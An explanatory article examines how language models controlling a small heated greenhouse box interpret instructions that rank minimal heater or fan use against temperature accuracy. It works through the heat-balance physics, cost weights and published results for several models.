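# How language models follow plain-language trade-offs between competing objectives

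## What does a sentence such as "use the heater as little as possible" ask a model to do?

A large language model takes in text and produces text in reply. If the input is a thermometer reading and the output is a setting for a heater, the model works as a controller, a device that keeps some quantity near a value a person has chosen. A thermostat does this job with very little arithmetic. The attraction of a language model is that the person can state the aim in ordinary words and add a second aim, such as "keep the box at 28 °C, and use the heater as little as possible."

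Those two aims compete because a box at 28 °C in a room at 20 °C needs heat, and using the heater less is likely to leave the box colder. In conventional control engineering, an engineer decides how much temperature error to accept for a given saving in heat and writes that trade-off down as a number. A plain-language instruction leaves that number out, but the model still has to pick a heater setting every minute, and each setting implies some value for it.

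The most direct evidence on how models handle this comes from three papers that one research group at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) published in 2025 and 2026. All three concern the same small box, which is the running example here because it is simple enough to describe almost completely.

### The box and the loop

The box is a miniature greenhouse measuring 50 by 50 by 60 cm. *Large Language Models for Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025) describes a 100 W ceramic heater, intake and exhaust fans, and a live plant whose slow changes add some natural disturbance. The heater and fans are the actuators, the parts that can change the state of the system. The heater's duty cycle, the fraction of full power at which it runs, can be set from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. The fans switch on and off together.

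Østensen, Calero and colleagues (2026) write the physics as a single heat balance:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{H}{\rho V C_p} - \frac{F\,(T - T_{amb})}{V}$$

The left side is how fast the inside temperature T changes. The first term on the right is the warming from the heater, which is its power H divided by the heat capacity of the air in the box (density ρ, volume V, specific heat C_p). The second term is the cooling from the fan, which moves air at a rate F and cools the box faster when the gap between the inside temperature and the room temperature T_amb is larger. The heater can only warm the box, and when the box is warmer than the room, the fan can only cool it, at most to room temperature.

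The equation is a simplification that treats the air as perfectly mixed and the walls as losing no heat. The real box was hottest near the heater, and predictions based on the rated heater power and airflow were wrong, so the team estimated both values from measurements. With those estimates, full heating with the fan off raises the simulated temperature by about a quarter of a degree per minute. In one step of the published simulation logs, the heater runs at 80% power with the fan on, and the temperature falls from 26.48 to 26.44 °C in a minute. With the heater and fan both off, the same model would have kept the box at 26.48 °C. This kind of heating is slack, meaning that the controller could cut it without making the temperature any less accurate.

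The setpoint is the value that the controller should reach and hold. In the NTNU experiments, Østensen and colleagues had their models follow a changing temperature setpoint for about 360 minutes, making one decision every 60 seconds. At each step the model receives three numbers as text (the temperature in the box, the temperature of the room and the setpoint) and returns a heater value, a fan command and a short explanation. The reply must be in JSON, a fixed data format, so that ordinary software can pass on the two commands without interpreting prose. If a plan fails the software's validity check, the software requests another.

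This is a closed loop, in which the model measures, acts, and measures the result before acting again. A mediocre guess is acceptable because the model can correct it. If a duty cycle of 0.5 is too low, the next reading shows that the box is still cold, and the model can raise the setting. In the 2026 experiments the readings came from a simulation of the box, while the two 2025 papers report runs on the physical one.

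To score a run, the researchers compute the tracking error, the gap between the measured temperature and the setpoint, and average its absolute size over all n steps. The result is the mean absolute error, or MAE:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |T_t - T_{sp,t}|$$

A run that is 1 °C off throughout has an MAE of 1 °C. So does a run that spends half its time on target and the other half 2 °C too cold, which might be worse for a plant. The papers also report average heater and fan use, and these figures and the MAE are the only evidence of whether a model balanced its aims. Small differences in MAE on the physical box don't mean much, because its temperature sensor had an uncertainty of ±0.5 °C. Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) concede in *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* that this makes it difficult to call any of their controllers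 better than the rest.

### The same wish written as a cost

For decades, engineers have expressed goals such as "reach the target but use the actuators sparingly" as a cost, a formula that gives every possible course of action a single number. A computer then searches for the course of action with the lowest number. Model predictive control (MPC) repeats this search at each time step. It takes a new measurement, simulates the next stretch of time, finds the sequence of heater and fan settings with the lowest cost, and applies only the first settings in the sequence.

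For the greenhouse, the MPC cost in the *Hybrid Modeling* paper comes down to this:

$$J = \sum_t \Big[\, w_T\,(T_{sp} - T_t)^2 + w_f\,u_{f,t}^2 + w_h\,u_{h,t}^2 \,\Big]$$

Here u_h is the heater's duty cycle and u_f is the fan's state. Control textbooks put the weights on error (only w_T here) in a matrix Q and the weights on actuator use (w_f and w_h) in a matrix R. A larger Q makes control more accurate, while a larger R reduces use of the heater and fan.

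Rasheed and colleagues set the weights for temperature, fan and heater to 10, 0 and 0 for a controller that ignored actuator use, and to 10, 1 and 1 for one that economised. With the second set, a minute at full heater power adds 1 to the penalty, and a minute at an error of e degrees adds 10e². The two are equal when e is the square root of 0.1, so this controller treats a minute of full heating as being as bad as a minute spent about 0.32 °C off target.

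Multiplying all the weights by the same factor doesn't change which action is best, so only the ratio between Q and R matters. That ratio sets how to trade degrees against heating, and the sentence "use the heater as little as possible" doesn't specify it.

A controller can work out from the physics of the box how much a given amount of heat will reduce the error, but not whether the reduction is worth the heat. In a textbook on linear systems, Hespanha explains that reducing the error takes a larger control signal, and that one constant in the cost function sets the trade-off between the two. As that constant grows without limit, the optimal controller does almost nothing. As it shrinks towards zero, the optimal controller uses as large a signal as accuracy requires. MathWorks' *What Is LQR Optimal Control?*, a tutorial from a maker of engineering software, gives the example of a chief executive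 who takes a helicopter and a student who rides a bicycle, each of whom has chosen optimally given what they care about.

The NTNU group's own work shows how open the choice is. Besides MPC, they trained a controller by reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The reward also included penalties for actuator use, but with different weights. The penalty was 0.1 points for a minute at full heat, 0.5 for a minute of fan use, and e plus half of e squared for a temperature error of e degrees. A minute of full heating was therefore penalised as much as an error of about 0.10 °C, and a minute of fan use as much as an error of about 0.41 °C. In the MPC version, both were equivalent to an error of 0.32 °C. The same researchers, working with the same box and the same general aim of economising, thus set heater penalties that differed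 by a factor of three relative to temperature error, and only one of their two controllers penalised the fan more than the heater. Neither choice is a mistake, because anyone who writes such an objective has to pick some weights. Chen, in *Linear Quadratic Optimal Control*, a set of lecture slides, counts it as an advantage of the method that the designer defines the performance measure explicitly and ahead of time.

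Squaring the heater power in the formula also affects which plan scores better. Ten minutes at half power and five minutes at full power use the same amount of energy, but under a squared penalty with weight 1, the first plan's penalty is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 and the second's is 5. An MPC controller with this penalty will therefore favor steady, moderate heating even where it saves no energy. "As little as possible" could refer to energy, minutes switched on, or peak power, and these can rank the same two plans differently. Most people probably mean energy, but the sentence doesn't specify it, and the MPC formula penalizes something slightly different.

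### Four ways to read the sentence

The phrase "as little as possible" leaves open which other needs must still be met. Someone who promises to use the car as little as possible still expects to get the shopping home, while someone on a strict diet who eats as little sugar as possible may well mean none. Applied to the heater, the phrase allows at least four readings, and they lead to very different temperatures.

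Under *strict priority to saving*, the controller first finds the options that use the least heat, then chooses the most accurate of those. No gain in accuracy, however large, can justify using more heat. The greenhouse heater can always be set to 0, so the controller never uses it, and the setpoint affects only the fan. When the setpoint is higher than the greenhouse can reach without heat, the controller misses it, however large the gap.

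One reading gives strict priority to the target temperature, so the controller reduces heater use only when doing so doesn't make it less accurate. Saving energy then only breaks ties between equally accurate options. Measured temperatures almost never tie exactly, so to be usable the rule needs a tolerance, such as "any option within half a degree counts as on target", which is one more number that the instruction doesn't contain.

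The sentence can be read as asking for a weighted trade-off, in which a large enough gain on one aim makes up for a loss on the other, at some exchange rate. The Q and R cost expresses this reading exactly. A controller that minimizes this cost will leave the room a little cold if that greatly reduces heater use, and will run the heater hard if the temperature error is large.

The sentence could mean a fixed budget, under which the controller may use up to some amount of heat and should get as close to the target as that allows. People often think about energy this way, with a ceiling on the monthly bill, but "as little as possible" gives no ceiling. The inputs that Østensen and colleagues list for each step also include no running total of heater use, so a model that tried to keep to a budget for the whole six hours would have to add up its use from earlier messages.

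If a person typed the sentence casually, the first reading would be an odd guess. Someone who wanted no heat at all would unplug the heater, and connecting it to a controller with a setpoint suggests that some heating is acceptable. This favours the second or third reading but doesn't decide between them.

The prompt in the NTNU experiments is less casual than "use the heater as little as possible", and also harder to interpret. The version without a penalty describes the two actuators, contains the sentence "Your goal is to drive the temperature T to the setpoint", and advises smaller control values when the error is small. For the penalty version, Østensen and colleagues inserted one more sentence. It makes accurate matching of the setpoint the "second priority" and continues, "the first priority is to have a minimal usage of the" heater or fan, depending on the experiment. This objective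 exists only in the prompt, with no cost function, training or outside optimiser to enforce it.

Taken literally, the inserted sentence gives strict priority to saving, but the sentence before it calls the setpoint the goal. A model can reconcile the two by pursuing the setpoint only as far as minimal heating allows, which is not very far in a box that needs heat. Or it can take "priority" to mean "this matters a lot", as people often do. The researchers seem to have had the looser meaning in mind, since they describe the penalty scenarios as prioritising minimal use of an actuator "while still requiring accurate temperature tracking", and they wanted to test whether models could "balance competing objectives", which strict priority doesn't involve.

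This affects how to mark the answers. A controller that leaves the heater off for six hours while the box sits several degrees too cold has followed the stated order of priorities exactly, while one that cuts heating by a third and stays within a fraction of a degree of the target has violated it. The paper counts the second behaviour, which its two strongest models showed, as success, and most readers would agree. But those models succeeded by guessing what the researchers wanted and departing from the stated priorities.

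Both versions of the prompt include the advice to use smaller control values when the error is small. The "without penalty" condition therefore already contains a mild request for restraint near the setpoint, and the comparison between the two conditions measures what the ranking adds to that request.

In the earlier experiments with GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, Rasheed and colleagues used yet another wording. They asked which heater and fan values would maintain a given temperature. Without a penalty, the prompt also stressed that the greenhouse should match the target "exactly". With the penalty, they replaced that line with the ranking, which put minimal fan use first and accuracy second. The penalty prompt therefore adds a demand for saving and also drops the demand for exactness. If tracking gets worse in the penalty runs, either change could be responsible.

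Some of the worked examples in the same paper use even softer prompts, which give first priority to minimal use of the fan "when possible". One of them adds that the temperature should match the target "quite well". Both phrases put more weight on the target. "When possible" allows the model to run the fan if that is needed to meet the setpoint, and "quite well" implies a tolerance without stating one. A cost function would need a different number or formula to express each of these differences.

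### One decision, four answers

A single decision shows how far apart the readings are. In one of those worked examples, the box is at 27 °C, the target is 30 °C and the room is at 23 °C. GPT-4o used a forecasting tool, a neural network trained on recordings from the box, to try four constant heater settings with the fan off. The first three columns below follow from the published forecasts. The last three add a penalty for heat that the published example did not have, since its prompt told the model only to limit its use of the fan. This penalty is λ (lambda) times the heater's duty cycle and is added to the squared error, with λ serving as the exchange rate.

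| Heater | Final temperature | Error | Cost at λ = 2 | Cost at λ = 10 | Cost at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.80 °C | 3.20 °C | 10.24 | 10.24 | 10.24 |
| 0.5 | 28.43 °C | 1.57 °C | 3.46 | 7.46 | 12.46 |
| 0.8 | 28.93 °C | 1.07 °C | 2.74 | 9.14 | 17.14 |
| 1.0 | 30.08 °C | 0.08 °C | 2.01 | 10.01 | 20.01 |

An unused heater incurs no charge, so the cost in the first row is the same at every λ.

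Strict priority to saving sets the heater to 0 and lets the box cool to 26.80 °C, away from the target. Strict priority to the target sets it to 1.0, and a budget of half power sets it to 0.5. The weighted trade-off gives full power when λ is below about 4.9, half power from there to about 15.6, and no heat above that. The group's own MPC weights penalize heating so little relative to error that full power is easily the best choice.

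GPT-4o chose the 0.8 setting, which is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other option beats it on one aim without being worse on the other. All four options are Pareto-efficient, since each step up in heat brings the box closer to 30 °C. Yet no value of λ makes 0.8 the best choice. Going from 0.5 to 0.8 brings the box only half a degree closer to 30 °C, while going from 0.8 to 1.0 brings it another 1.15 °C closer for a smaller increase in heat. Any λ that favors 0.8 over 0.5 therefore also favors 1.0 over 0.8.

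Choosing 0.8 can still be rational. A budget of 0.8 selects it, and so does a rule such as "get within 1.1 °C, then use as little heat as you can". Squaring the heater charge, as the MPC cost does, also selects it, but only for λ between about 3.16 and 3.38. An observer who sees a controller choose 0.8 therefore can't infer an exchange rate without first assuming which kind of rule the controller follows.

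The best setting depends as much on the temperature forecast as on the rule. Three of the four predictions lie almost exactly on a straight line, and the prediction for 0.8 falls about half a degree below it. Nothing in the heat balance explains this dip, so it is probably an artefact of the neural network. Rasheed and colleagues also report forecasts for the same situation from a second tool, which combines the heat balance with a learned correction. It predicts only 28.97 °C at full heat and 28.83 °C at 0.8. With these forecasts and the original, unsquared charge, 0.8 is the best setting for λ between about 1.5 and 3.7. At λ = 4, full power is best according to the first tool's forecasts, and half power is best according to the second's. A model working from the prompt alone has neither λ nor a forecast, so it has to guess how warm the box will get at a given setting and decide how much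 that warmth is worth.

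## What did models do when told to spare the heater or the fan?

Østensen and colleagues had five language models make that guess once a minute for about six hours. Four are open models, which anyone can download and run: Google's Gemma-3 (1 billion parameters), Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini (3.8 billion), Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral (7 billion), and Alibaba's Qwen-3 (14 billion). Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. The fifth model is GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published. The researchers class Gemma-3 and Phi-4 Mini as low-complexity models, Mistral as mid-complexity, and Qwen-3 and GPT-4o as high-complexity.

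Each model ran the simulated box with no penalty, with a penalty on the heater, and with a penalty on the fan. These conditions differed only in the sentence that ranks minimal use of the heater (or the fan) above accuracy. Each model's no-penalty run is the baseline for its other two, since a model that barely heats under the penalty may barely heat without it too.

### Qwen-3 and GPT-4o

Qwen-3 tracked the setpoint best in every condition. Its mean absolute error was 0.086 °C without a penalty, 0.098 °C with the heater penalty and 0.104 °C with the fan penalty. Even without a penalty, it used less heater and fan than GPT-4o or Mistral. The heater penalty cut its average heating substantially. Its fan use also fell, presumably because there was less surplus heat to blow out. The fan penalty cut its fan use again.

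It is harder to say how much heat Qwen-3 saved, because the paper shows heater and fan use only as bars in a chart, without values. One can still work out how large a saving would justify the lost accuracy by using the weights in the group's own MPC, which penalizes the squared error plus a tenth of the squared duty cycle. If the error is treated as constant through the run, going from 0.086 to 0.098 °C adds about 0.002 to the penalty for each minute. Turning the heater down from 50% to 47% power removes about 0.003, which more than offsets that. The researchers call the saving substantial, so by this standard it was almost certainly a good trade.

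GPT-4o was less accurate than Qwen-3 throughout. With the heater penalty, its MAE stayed below 0.2 °C, its heating peaks were lower, and it seems to have used slightly less heat than Qwen-3. It did worse with the fan penalty. It cut its fan use more than Qwen-3 did, but it was slow to cool the box after each temperature peak, and the temperature swung around the setpoint more than before. Østensen and colleagues call the loss of accuracy significant but give no figure for it in the text. Only the fan can cool the simulated box when the setpoint falls.

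In an earlier test on a physical box, GPT-4o apparently lost no accuracy when asked to spare the fan, although much the same request had made it a good deal less accurate in the other box. Rasheed and colleagues ran GPT-4o from the prompt alone, with and without a fan penalty. The penalty made only a modest difference because GPT-4o was already sparing with the fan, and the run with the penalty was nearly as accurate as the best of their controllers. Their prompt was worded differently, and the fan probably mattered less because a real acrylic box leaks heat through its walls.

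### Mistral 7B

Without a penalty, Mistral tracked the temperature fairly well, with an MAE below 1 °C, although the box lagged the setpoint by 15 to 20 minutes and the heater came on in short, powerful bursts. With the heater penalty, Mistral almost stopped heating and relied on the fan to control the temperature. Its MAE rose to 6.536 °C, the worst of the five.

A few published numbers allow a rough reconstruction of Mistral's run. The room was at 20 °C. Half an hour into the run, the setpoint was 26.83 °C and Mistral's box was at 23.86 °C, with the heater off and the fan on. Judging from the simulation logs, the fan removes about 4% of the gap between box and room every minute, halving it roughly every 18 minutes. With the same settings for another hour, the box would have come within half a degree of room temperature. If the setpoint averaged 26 or 27 °C, an MAE of 6.5 °C means the box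 stayed close to room temperature for most of the six hours.

The heater penalty doesn't explain why Mistral ran the fan. With both actuators off, the simulated box holds its temperature. At the same minute in the same condition, Phi-4 Mini had the heater at 1% and the fan off, and its box was 1.65 °C warmer than Mistral's. Running the fan when the box is already too cold saves no heat and increases the error, so it is a mistake on any reading of the instruction. Østensen and colleagues note that the fan might spread warm air around the enclosure, but the simulation's heat balance treats the air as perfectly mixed, so this would not have helped.

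With the fan penalty, Mistral almost stopped using the fan, held the heater nearly constant with a few peaks, and let the temperature climb throughout the run. Again, the instruction did not require this heater pattern. In a box that loses no heat, a controller that avoids the fan has to be careful with the heater.

In both runs, Mistral followed the first priority almost exactly but mishandled the actuator it was free to use. This narrower diagnosis fits the runs better than Østensen and colleagues' conclusion that Mistral understood the penalty but could not manage the trade-off.

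### The two smallest models

Gemma-3 and Phi-4 Mini were already failing without a penalty, leaving the fan on and the heater very low while the box was several degrees too cold. With the heater penalty, both used more heat when they were supposed to use less. The extra heat improved Gemma-3's tracking, though it was still poor, so anyone who looked only at its MAE would think the penalty had helped.

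Phi-4 Mini improved under the fan penalty for a similar reason. Much of its trouble in the first run came from running the fan when the box was already cold. With the penalty, it ran the fan far less and relied mostly on the heater. The researchers doubt that Phi-4 Mini understood the box any better, and one of their test cases supports that doubt. When the box was at 25 °C and the setpoint was 20 °C, Phi-4 Mini set the heater to full power and left the fan off, both with no penalty and with the fan penalty. Such a controller can still score decently if the box mostly needs heat.

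### The same state under three prompts

When a model heats less, it soon has a colder box to control, so six-hour averages mix its response to the penalty with the effects of that response. Comparing decisions in identical states avoids this problem. *Energy Vision–Language–Action* (2026), a benchmark for controlling home batteries, similarly varies the stated objective while keeping the operating conditions fixed. Østensen and colleagues publish a few decisions made in identical states for each model. The table gives the heater's duty cycle and the fan command for a box at 25 °C with a setpoint of 30 °C and a room at 20 °C.

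| Model | No penalty | Heater penalty | Fan penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 1.00, fan on | 1.00, fan on | 0.00, fan on |
| Phi-4 Mini 3.8B | 1.00, fan off | 0.10, fan off | 1.00, fan off |
| Mistral 7B | 0.10, fan off | 0.10, fan on | 0.10, fan off |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.80, fan off | 0.20, fan off | 0.50, fan off |
| GPT-4o | 0.80, fan off | 0.50, fan off | 0.50, fan off |

Qwen-3 and GPT-4o both chose 0.80 without a penalty, but when the same penalty sentence was added, one chose 0.20 and the other 0.50. At the rate in the simulation logs, a heater would close the 5 °C gap in about 25 minutes at 0.80, 40 minutes at 0.50, and 100 minutes at 0.20. All three settings use the same total heat because the simulated box loses none. In this state, a lower setting therefore mostly postpones heating. It saves energy only if it prevents an overshoot or if the setpoint drops before the box reaches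 it.

Phi-4 Mini's heater setting went from full power to 0.10, a clear response to the heater penalty. Østensen and colleagues write that the model did not understand the penalty, because its heater use rose over the run as a whole. Both findings can hold if the penalty affected only some of its decisions. Gemma-3 showed no sign of understanding either penalty here. Under the fan penalty, it turned off the heater and left the fan running.

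Under the heater penalty, Mistral kept the heater at 0.10 and turned on the fan. At that setting the heater adds about 0.03 °C a minute, while the fan removes about 0.19 °C, so a box that was 5 °C too cold would have got colder. Since the model made this mistake in a single test state, the length of the run can't have caused it.

In the last column, Qwen-3 and GPT-4o both cut the heater from 0.80 to 0.50, even though the fan penalty didn't mention the heater and both already had the fan off. This could be sensible, since gentler heating is less likely to overshoot and an overshoot would need the fan. But the models may also have treated a request to spare one thing as a request for restraint in general. Results from the two smallest models offer some support for this. With the box exactly at its setpoint, both ran the fan needlessly when there was no penalty and switched it off under either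 penalty, including the one that mentioned only the heater. An extra condition with an equally long sentence that asked for no saving would help show how much of the change comes from the trade-off itself. A user who only wanted a quieter fan might get slower heating too.

GPT-4o also seems to have treated the two penalties differently. When the box was 5 °C too cold and using the heater carried a penalty, it ran the heater at half power. When the box was 5 °C too hot and using the fan carried a penalty, it left the fan off, whereas Qwen-3 and Mistral turned it on. Leaving the fan off is the right choice if saving takes strict priority. It would also make sense to someone who expected the box to cool by itself, as most real boxes do.

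### Which reading do the scores reward?

Østensen and colleagues conclude that the high-complexity models can pursue both objectives and the smaller ones can't. They judge this mainly by MAE, which the prompt puts second. A ranking that followed the prompt would be based on heater or fan use, with MAE used only to break ties.

That changes the order considerably. In the heater condition, Mistral moves from last to first because it used almost no heat. GPT-4o ranks above Qwen-3 under both penalties because it apparently used the heater a little less in one condition and clearly used the fan less in the other. Gemma-3 falls to last in the heater condition because it used the most heat, and its improved MAE no longer helps it.

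Even on this ranking Mistral is a poor controller, since it could have used just as little heat with the fan off and kept the box warmer. Its near-zero heating followed the literal wording of the prompt, but a weighted trade-off can hardly justify it. Suppose each run is scored by its squared error plus λ times the duty cycle, as in the worked example with four heater settings, and lower scores are better. Mistral's MAE of 6.536 °C means an average squared error of at least 42.7, while perfect tracking would score at most λ, even with the heater at full power all the time. A user would therefore need a λ above about 43 to prefer Mistral's run to perfect tracking. In the group's own MPC, a minute at full power adds only 0.1 on the same scale.

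Qwen-3 and GPT-4o treated the stated first priority as weaker than a strict ranking, which is probably what an engineer would want. Both models' choices would have been bad for a user who meant the ranking literally, for instance because the heater was draining a battery that also ran something vital.

The experiment can't show which of the looser readings the two models followed. A controller that cuts only the heat it doesn't need would produce much the same figures as one that gives up a little accuracy for a large enough saving. To tell them apart, someone would have to vary the strength of the request, from "save a little heat if you can" to "save heat even if the box gets a degree too cold", and check whether heater use falls as the request gets stronger. Østensen and colleagues used one strength and one wording, changing only the name of the actuator.

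### How much rests on a single run?

The study reports no repeated runs or error bars. Mistral's jump from below 1 °C to 6.5 °C is still too large to attribute to chance, especially since the model made the same mistake with the fan in the separate test state. Qwen-3's increase from 0.086 to 0.098 °C could result from the saving, or it could be ordinary variation between runs with the same prompt.

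Bhatt, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ThermoLLM*, give some idea of how much repeated runs can differ. They had a language model choose the heating and cooling setpoints for a simulated five-zone office, and ran the same summer week in Arizona five times. Energy use averaged 304.80 kWh, with a standard deviation of only 0.27 kWh. They then tested a rival design, DARLIN, with the same model, settings and stated goal. ThermoLLM gives the model a structured description of the building and its recent behaviour, while DARLIN gives it summaries of research papers. DARLIN averaged 335.04 kWh, with a standard deviation of 35.61 kWh, about 11% of the mean. They set the model's sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to zero in both tests. Repeatability can therefore depend heavily on what else is in the prompt, and a single greenhouse run can't show how much its results would vary if repeated.

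In the published greenhouse decisions for minute 30 of the no-penalty run, the setpoint is 26.36 °C for Qwen-3 and GPT-4o but 26.83 °C for the other three models, although all five should have been following the same profile. The setpoint rises by about 0.09 °C a minute in the simulation logs, so the two values would be about five minutes apart. The most likely explanation is a mislabelled minute. The discrepancy probably doesn't affect the MAE figures, but it makes the minute-30 decisions a poor basis for comparing Qwen-3 or GPT-4o with and without a penalty.

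The conclusion about model size is weaker than the one about individual models. Only one model of each size was tested, and the models also differ in age, maker and training. Mistral 7B, from 2023, is the oldest of the five. Qwen-3 dates from 2025, and its developers trained it to reason step by step. Østensen and colleagues point out that Qwen-3 beat GPT-4o and that size can't be the whole explanation. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2025 might have handled the heater penalty well.

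### What newer models add

Nobody appears to have tested a 2026 model under the same three conditions. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, still uses the GPT-4o greenhouse tests as its example of direct closed-loop control on a physical testbed. The most similar tests of newer models always give them both aims, so they show what balance a model struck but not how much the request to save affected it.

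In *ThermoLLM*, one of these, the prompt asked a model that Bhatt and colleagues call GPT Sol-6 to reduce both discomfort and energy use, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. ThermoLLM used less energy and caused less discomfort than a conventional predictive controller in all six combinations of city and season, and than a controller trained by reinforcement learning in five of the six. DARLIN struck a different balance from ThermoLLM in two of the six cases, using less energy but leaving people less comfortable. In Arizona in January, for example, 14.72% of readings in occupied rooms fell outside the comfort range with DARLIN, against 9.09% with ThermoLLM. Both systems had the same model and goal, so the balance shifted with the background information and the way each system used it.

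Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026), in *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, reversed the order of priorities in the greenhouse prompt. They made high yield the primary objective and avoiding unnecessary fertiliser and water the secondary one. Their system used GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, in several roles to manage a simulated wheat crop for 241 days. The crop yielded 4,152 kg per hectare, 69% of what a controller trained by reinforcement learning achieved in the same conditions, with 12% as much nitrogen and 15% as much irrigation.

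If yield strictly came first, the system should have added fertiliser or water for as long as either raised the yield. The low yield may mean that the saving aim had more influence than its second place implies, or that GPT-5.6 Luna didn't know the crop would benefit. A run without the saving aim would help to separate the two explanations, but Kaushik and colleagues don't report one. They define a weight λ for the trade-off between yield and resources but give no value for it. Low resource use didn't always go with a low yield. Under different weather and on different soil, the same system harvested 6,519 kg per hectare with somewhat more fertiliser and water, while the trained controller almost completely failed.

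GPT-5, released in 2025, was tested similarly in building ventilation. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) reports a trade-off between energy and ventilation in a five-day trial. A controller trained by reinforcement learning did best on every measure of temperature and carbon dioxide. The researchers caution that lower electricity use doesn't by itself establish better control. Similarly, Phi-4 Mini's good score under the fan penalty doesn't by itself establish accuracy.

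The most recent models in this literature were given a different task. In *ControlHarbor*, Wei, Ali and Reichwald (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5 to write controllers as Python programs, then graded the programs against requirements in a fixed order. The programs matched controllers trained by reinforcement learning on every task that required this, but only in a minority of sessions. If the researchers had run only one session per task, they would probably have missed most of these successes.

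## When does sparing an actuator cost accuracy?

Turning an actuator down reduces accuracy only if the setpoint required the use that was cut. The rest of its use is slack, as when a heater and a fan run against each other. Under tracking pressure, the simulated greenhouse can't follow the setpoint without the actuator that the model was told to spare, so any reduction in its use increases the error. Averages over a whole run mix the two cases, but the greenhouse's physics is simple enough to separate them with arithmetic.

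### What the box needs from minute to minute

Østensen and colleagues don't state how fast the heater warms the simulated box or how fast the fan cools it, but their appendix prints several minute-by-minute forecasts from the simulator. One of these, for a plan that Qwen-3 tried out, is enough to put numbers into the heat balance:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} \;\approx\; 0.26\,u_h - 0.039\,(T - T_{amb})\,u_f$$

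The result is in °C per minute. T and T_amb are the temperatures of the box and the room, u_h is the heater's duty cycle, and u_f is 1 when the fan is on and 0 when off. Each minute, full heating adds 0.26 °C and the fan removes 3.9% of the temperature gap between the box and the room. These two rates also reproduce a separate ten-minute forecast, for a GPT-4o plan with the fan on throughout, to within 0.03 °C at every minute.

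With the room at 20 °C and the box at 26 °C, running the fan for a minute cools the box by about 0.23 °C. The heater needs 0.9 minutes at full power to replace that heat, so an hour of unnecessary fan use takes about 54 minutes of full heating to offset. The fan removes heat faster when the box is warmer, and at 30 °C it removes heat 1.5 times as fast as the heater can supply it.

With the fan always on, the box can't get warmer than about 26.7 °C even at full heat, because the heater and fan cancel out at that temperature. Gemma-3 chose these settings when the box was at 25 °C and the setpoint was 30 °C. If it had kept them, the box would have warmed by less than 0.07 °C a minute and levelled off more than 3 °C below the setpoint.

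In the published forecasts, the setpoint rises by about 0.09 °C a minute and then levels off at 27 °C. The table shows the least actuator use needed to track this rise, hold a constant setpoint, or track a fall at the same rate.

| Setpoint | Heater | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Rising by 0.09 °C a minute | about 35% power | off |
| Level | off | off |
| Falling by 0.09 °C a minute, near 26 °C | off | on about two minutes in five |

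Any actuator use above these amounts can be cut without losing accuracy. A heater penalty can therefore reduce tracking accuracy only while the setpoint rises, and a fan penalty only while it falls.

The middle row would be wrong for most real boxes, which need some heat to stay warm. The simulated box needs none because the equation leaves out heat loss through the walls. GPT-4o tried a plan that kept the heater at half power after the setpoint levelled off at 27 °C, which is a sensible guess for a box that loses heat, but the forecast temperature ended 1.06 °C too high.

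These rates apply to the six-hour runs only if those runs were simulated. That is much more likely than that they used the physical box, though the paper isn't entirely clear. It refers in places to a real-world system, and it attributes some of the fan's effects to the spreading of warm air, which can't happen in a perfectly mixed box. But it also describes sending the models values "from the simulated model", and the room is at exactly 20 °C in every decision in the appendix's tables. Qwen-3's average error of 0.086 °C would also mean little on the physical box, where the sensor is uncertain by half a degree.

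### Where the saved heat came from

In the simulated box, heat from the heater either stays in the air or leaves through the fan, so all of it can be accounted for. The heater settings in Qwen-3's ten-minute trial plan add up to 8.2 minutes at full power. Following the setpoint required 3.7 of those minutes, less than half of the total. The fan ran for three minutes and removed as much heat as the heater produces in 2.9 minutes at full power. The remaining 1.6 minutes of heating left the box 0.41 °C too warm.

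Over a six-hour run, too, the total heating equals the net warming of the box plus the heat the fan removed. Two runs that stay close to the same setpoint have almost the same net warming. Even if one ended a full degree colder, that would explain a difference of less than four full-power minutes of heating out of 360. Any larger saving has to come from the fan removing less heat.

Under the heater penalty, Qwen-3 and GPT-4o both kept their average error below 0.2 °C, and Østensen and colleagues report that both substantially reduced their heating. Nearly all of the heat they saved must therefore have been unnecessary for accuracy. The researchers credit the drop in fan use that came with it to the two models' better understanding of the system. But any controller that tracks this well with less heat must also use the fan less, because there is less heat to remove.

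The heater test was therefore hardly a test of competing objectives for a model that had been running its heater against its fan. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers report that Qwen-3, working without the simulator, left the fan on for long, continuous periods and ran the heater at a consistently higher duty cycle. A model operating this way could use its heater much less without losing accuracy.

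Reducing actuator use without losing accuracy still takes some competence. Without a penalty, Mistral used the heater and fan about as much as GPT-4o did, so it probably also had some unnecessary use to cut. When the prompt prioritized minimal heating, Mistral cut nearly all of its heating, including heating it needed.

Once the slack is gone, saving heat reduces accuracy. Skipping one minute of full-power heating while the setpoint rises leaves the simulated box 0.26 °C colder. Because the box neither loses nor gains heat by itself, it stays below target until the heater makes up the difference or the setpoint comes down. If the setpoint levels off for an hour, saving that minute of heating leaves the box 0.26 °C below target for the whole hour. In a leaky box, the shortfall would fade because a colder box loses less heat to the room.

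### When the setpoint falls

Fan use is harder to reduce than heater use, although the two penalties are symmetric in principle, because only the heater can follow a rise in the target temperature and only the fan can follow a fall. A controller can adjust the heater finely, in steps of 5% that each change the temperature by about 0.01 °C a minute. The fan is either on or off, and near 26 °C the smallest possible reduction, a single minute, leaves the box 0.23 °C warmer. The fan also cools less as the box approaches room temperature, removing less than 0.04 °C a minute when the box is only 1 °C warmer than the room.

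A controller can reduce its need for the fan by never overheating the box, because the fan later has to remove any excess heat. But the controller can't prevent the setpoint from falling. The models in the penalty runs saw only the current setpoint, so they couldn't anticipate a fall and stop heating early.

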